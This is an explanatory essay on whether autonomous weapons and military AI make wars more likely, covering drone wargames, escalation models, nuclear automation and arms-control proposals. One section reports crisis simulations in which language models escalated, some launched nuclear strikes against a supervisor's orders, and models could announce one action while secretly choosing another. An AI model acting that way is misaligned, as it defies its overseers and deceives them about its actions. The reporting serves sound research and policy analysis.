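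Real incidents differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed a game that varied only the aircraft. Twenty-eight people, most of them from the US armed forces, formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had died.

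None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions or a show of force, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would all be crewed-aircraft teams was 1 in 35. In a follow-up survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

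Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that a rival may shoot down more drones if restraint leads it to expect no retaliation. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* reports that countries have no settled view of which attacks on uncrewed systems are unacceptable. The experiments used remotely piloted aircraft, so they show the effect of taking the pilot out of the aircraft rather than of letting software pick targets.

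An earlier version of Lin-Greenberg's paper argued that drones make force more frequent but each crisis less likely to escalate. The expected number of wars is

number of incidents × chance that an incident becomes a war

If crewed patrols cause ten incidents in a decade, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the expected number of wars is 0.5. If drones cause 30 incidents with a 1 percent chance each, the expected number falls to 0.3, but at 2 percent each it rises to 0.6. Nobody has measured the number of incidents or their chance of starting a war well enough to know which case is closer to reality.

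### Can machines escalate before people step in?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a widespread fear of "flash wars", the military equivalent of the stock-market crash of May 2010. In that crash, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. A five-second pause in trading one futures contract helped end the fall, but no authority could impose such a pause on two armies.

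How fast a clash grows depends on the software's rules as well as its speed. Suppose each side's machines answer an attack with *k* times the force of the last one. After *n* replies, the force is *k*^*n* times the original. If *k* is 1.2 and each reply takes ten seconds, the force grows 237-fold in five minutes. If people reply once an hour, the same growth takes 30 hours, which gives the two sides time to talk. If *k* is 0.8, the exchange dies out, and faster machines end it sooner.

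RAND explored such risks in a war game set in a future East Asia, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. An account by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the main moves:

1. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
2. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
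3. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
4. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
5. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves listed here suggest that misunderstanding contributed at least as much, because the Americans could not interpret a plan that came from a machine. The moves also qualify Lin-Greenberg's result, since both sides treated attacks on uncrewed targets as low-stakes, but the losses added up until the allies decided to sink a submarine with people aboard.

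After running a single war game, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, as on the allied side, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This may be because a country with soldiers at risk seems more committed to fighting. One game cannot show how often such a crisis would escalate.

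Speed could also make a war harder to end. Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for human control. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, warns that leaders might then struggle to end a war. A simpler problem is that some weapons cannot receive an order to stop. If a loitering munition without a radio link has two hours of fuel left when a ceasefire starts at noon, it may still attack as late as two o'clock.

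### Does speed reward striking first?

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls a situation stable if neither side feels pressure to attack merely because the other might (Horowitz 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Faster weapons can increase that pressure. Suppose a leader values peace at 100, starting a war by surprise attack at 50, and suffering such an attack at 0. Attacking looks better than waiting only if the leader thinks the enemy is more than 50 percent likely to attack. If faster weapons raise the value of striking first to 80, attacking looks better once the leader thinks an enemy attack is more than 20 percent likely.

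Ukraine surprised Russia in June 2025 by using small drones hidden in lorries to hit bombers at several air bases. But bombers parked in the open are easy targets. An army with thousands of drones in scattered sheds is harder to disarm in one attack, so an enemy gains less by striking first. Faster detection can also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control, so the pessimistic arguments may overestimate how reckless they would be.

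### What do simulated crises show about real leaders?

Language models now help military staffs compare options, so researchers have tested how they act as leaders in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

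*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

Payne's own study pitted three models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

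| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic nuclear attack, or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, all through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 played cautiously in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six. With a deadline, it used them in every game, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent. An officer who tells a model that time is running out might therefore get much more aggressive advice.

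The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Because only models played, the study cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. The models' developers have since released newer ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

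Games with people have limits too. Lin-Greenberg stresses that they can show an action is plausible but cannot predict a real crisis. Nobody dies if a player blunders, so players may take more risks than they would in office. The players in Lin-Greenberg's games were also planners advising a commander, without a president's worries about an election. The most trustworthy finding is the difference between two versions of the same game, because the artificial setting affects both, so Lin-Greenberg's result is stronger evidence about leaders than the number of nuclear strikes in Payne's games.

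### Weak states, armed groups and nervous rulers

Cheap drones give weaker forces options that once required an air force or navy. According to an older count in Small Wars Journal, more than 90 countries and non-state groups operated drones. In June 2024 Yemen's Houthi movement hit the cargo ship Tutor with an uncrewed boat in the Red Sea, and the ship later sank. Groups like this can already steer such weapons remotely, but automatic guidance would reduce their need for skilled pilots and help them attack through jamming.

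Whether autonomous weapons cause more wars depends on who gets them. A small country that can use them to sink an invasion fleet may deter an invasion. An armed group with no territory to lose is harder to deter. A drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to trace to its owner, so the victim of an attack might retaliate against the wrong government.

Machines could also make rulers less dependent on soldiers who might refuse orders. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Horowitz argues that autocrats, who often distrust their own armies, could have a few loyalists run large robotic forces from a central post. If an operation needs 50 commanders and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 64 percent. With five operators it is 10 percent, and a ruler could pick them for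 loyalty.

Robotic forces still need mechanics, programmers and suppliers, any of whom could sabotage the machines or refuse to cooperate. A ruler may also fear that whoever runs the central control post could seize power. The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it yet, and it applies more directly to repression at home than to war between states.

### Are the United States and China forced to race?

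The United States already uses armed uncrewed boats and the Maven targeting software, and has ordered uncrewed combat jets. China has displayed comparable jets and vessels, though the displays reveal little about their software, and it uses drones to watch disputed waters.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026). He aimed to use drones to hold off a Chinese attack for a month and gain time for other forces. Chinese planners may see these drones as a threat and build more of their own, even if both governments want only to defend themselves.

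A simple model shows when such a race is forced. The invented scores below rank the outcomes for each country, with the American score first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States scores higher by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. But if racing while the other held back brought only 2.5 instead of 4, neither would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. They would then need confidence in each other more than new weapons.

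Drones that must work through jamming resemble the first case. Other decisions leave more choice, such as how much testing a weapon gets or whether it may attack people. In 2021 a commission created by Congress urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. It also warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. Although no rival kept the commission from saying more, only four of its report's 756 pages dealt with reducing that danger, according to the Arms Control Association.

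Fear of a rival may also shape public opinion. In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people expect other countries to build military AI anyway, though the survey cannot confirm this.

### Why nuclear automation tempts

A nuclear power deters attack if it can strike back after being hit. Horowitz expects governments that doubt they could do this to be the most tempted by automation, and names Russia, North Korea and Pakistan. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the high command did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Supporters of such a system can argue that it calms a crisis, because leaders who are sure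 of retaliation need not launch on an uncertain warning. Payne also cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that an automated threat may be more believable.

The danger is a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. New software would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks. If it checked the sky once a minute and was wrong once in a million checks, it would report a false attack about every two years, and a person would have to recognise each one as false.

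AI could increase the temptation by helping an enemy to find missile launchers and submarines. But a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres from where it was found when a missile arrives half an hour later. The sea also makes it hard for small underwater drones to track a submarine and report its position.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Horowitz does not list Russia among the countries that have made such a commitment. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin announced a test of Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater craft designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

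The US–Chinese statement is a political promise without inspections. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president could keep the promise and still order a launch because of a false alarm. In 2026 Horowitz proposed adding rules on human involvement in early warning. Nuclear arms control more widely has meanwhile weakened. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

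### Hotlines, incident agreements and shared tests

The UN talks show no sign of producing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but governments can still make accidents less dangerous. Sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on responsible military AI. CNAS (2024) argues that two countries may agree on rules more easily than a large group, and that others may then follow.

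Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. It would give the parties a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Existing rules fit such systems badly because some require human lookouts and others cover only crewed vessels, according to a CNAS scholar interviewed by Breaking Defense. A new agreement could set minimum distances, require uncrewed craft to identify themselves and establish procedures for returning captured ones.

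Armies could also agree on common tests without revealing their software. They might check whether a drone stops attacking when it loses its link, or whether a patrol boat holds fire when another vessel comes too close. Each side would want the other's machines to pass, because a malfunction could start a war neither wants. As with a treaty, a rival could still change the settings afterwards.

Hotlines help only if somebody answers and can stop the machines in time. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down an uncrewed Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and China declined the call.
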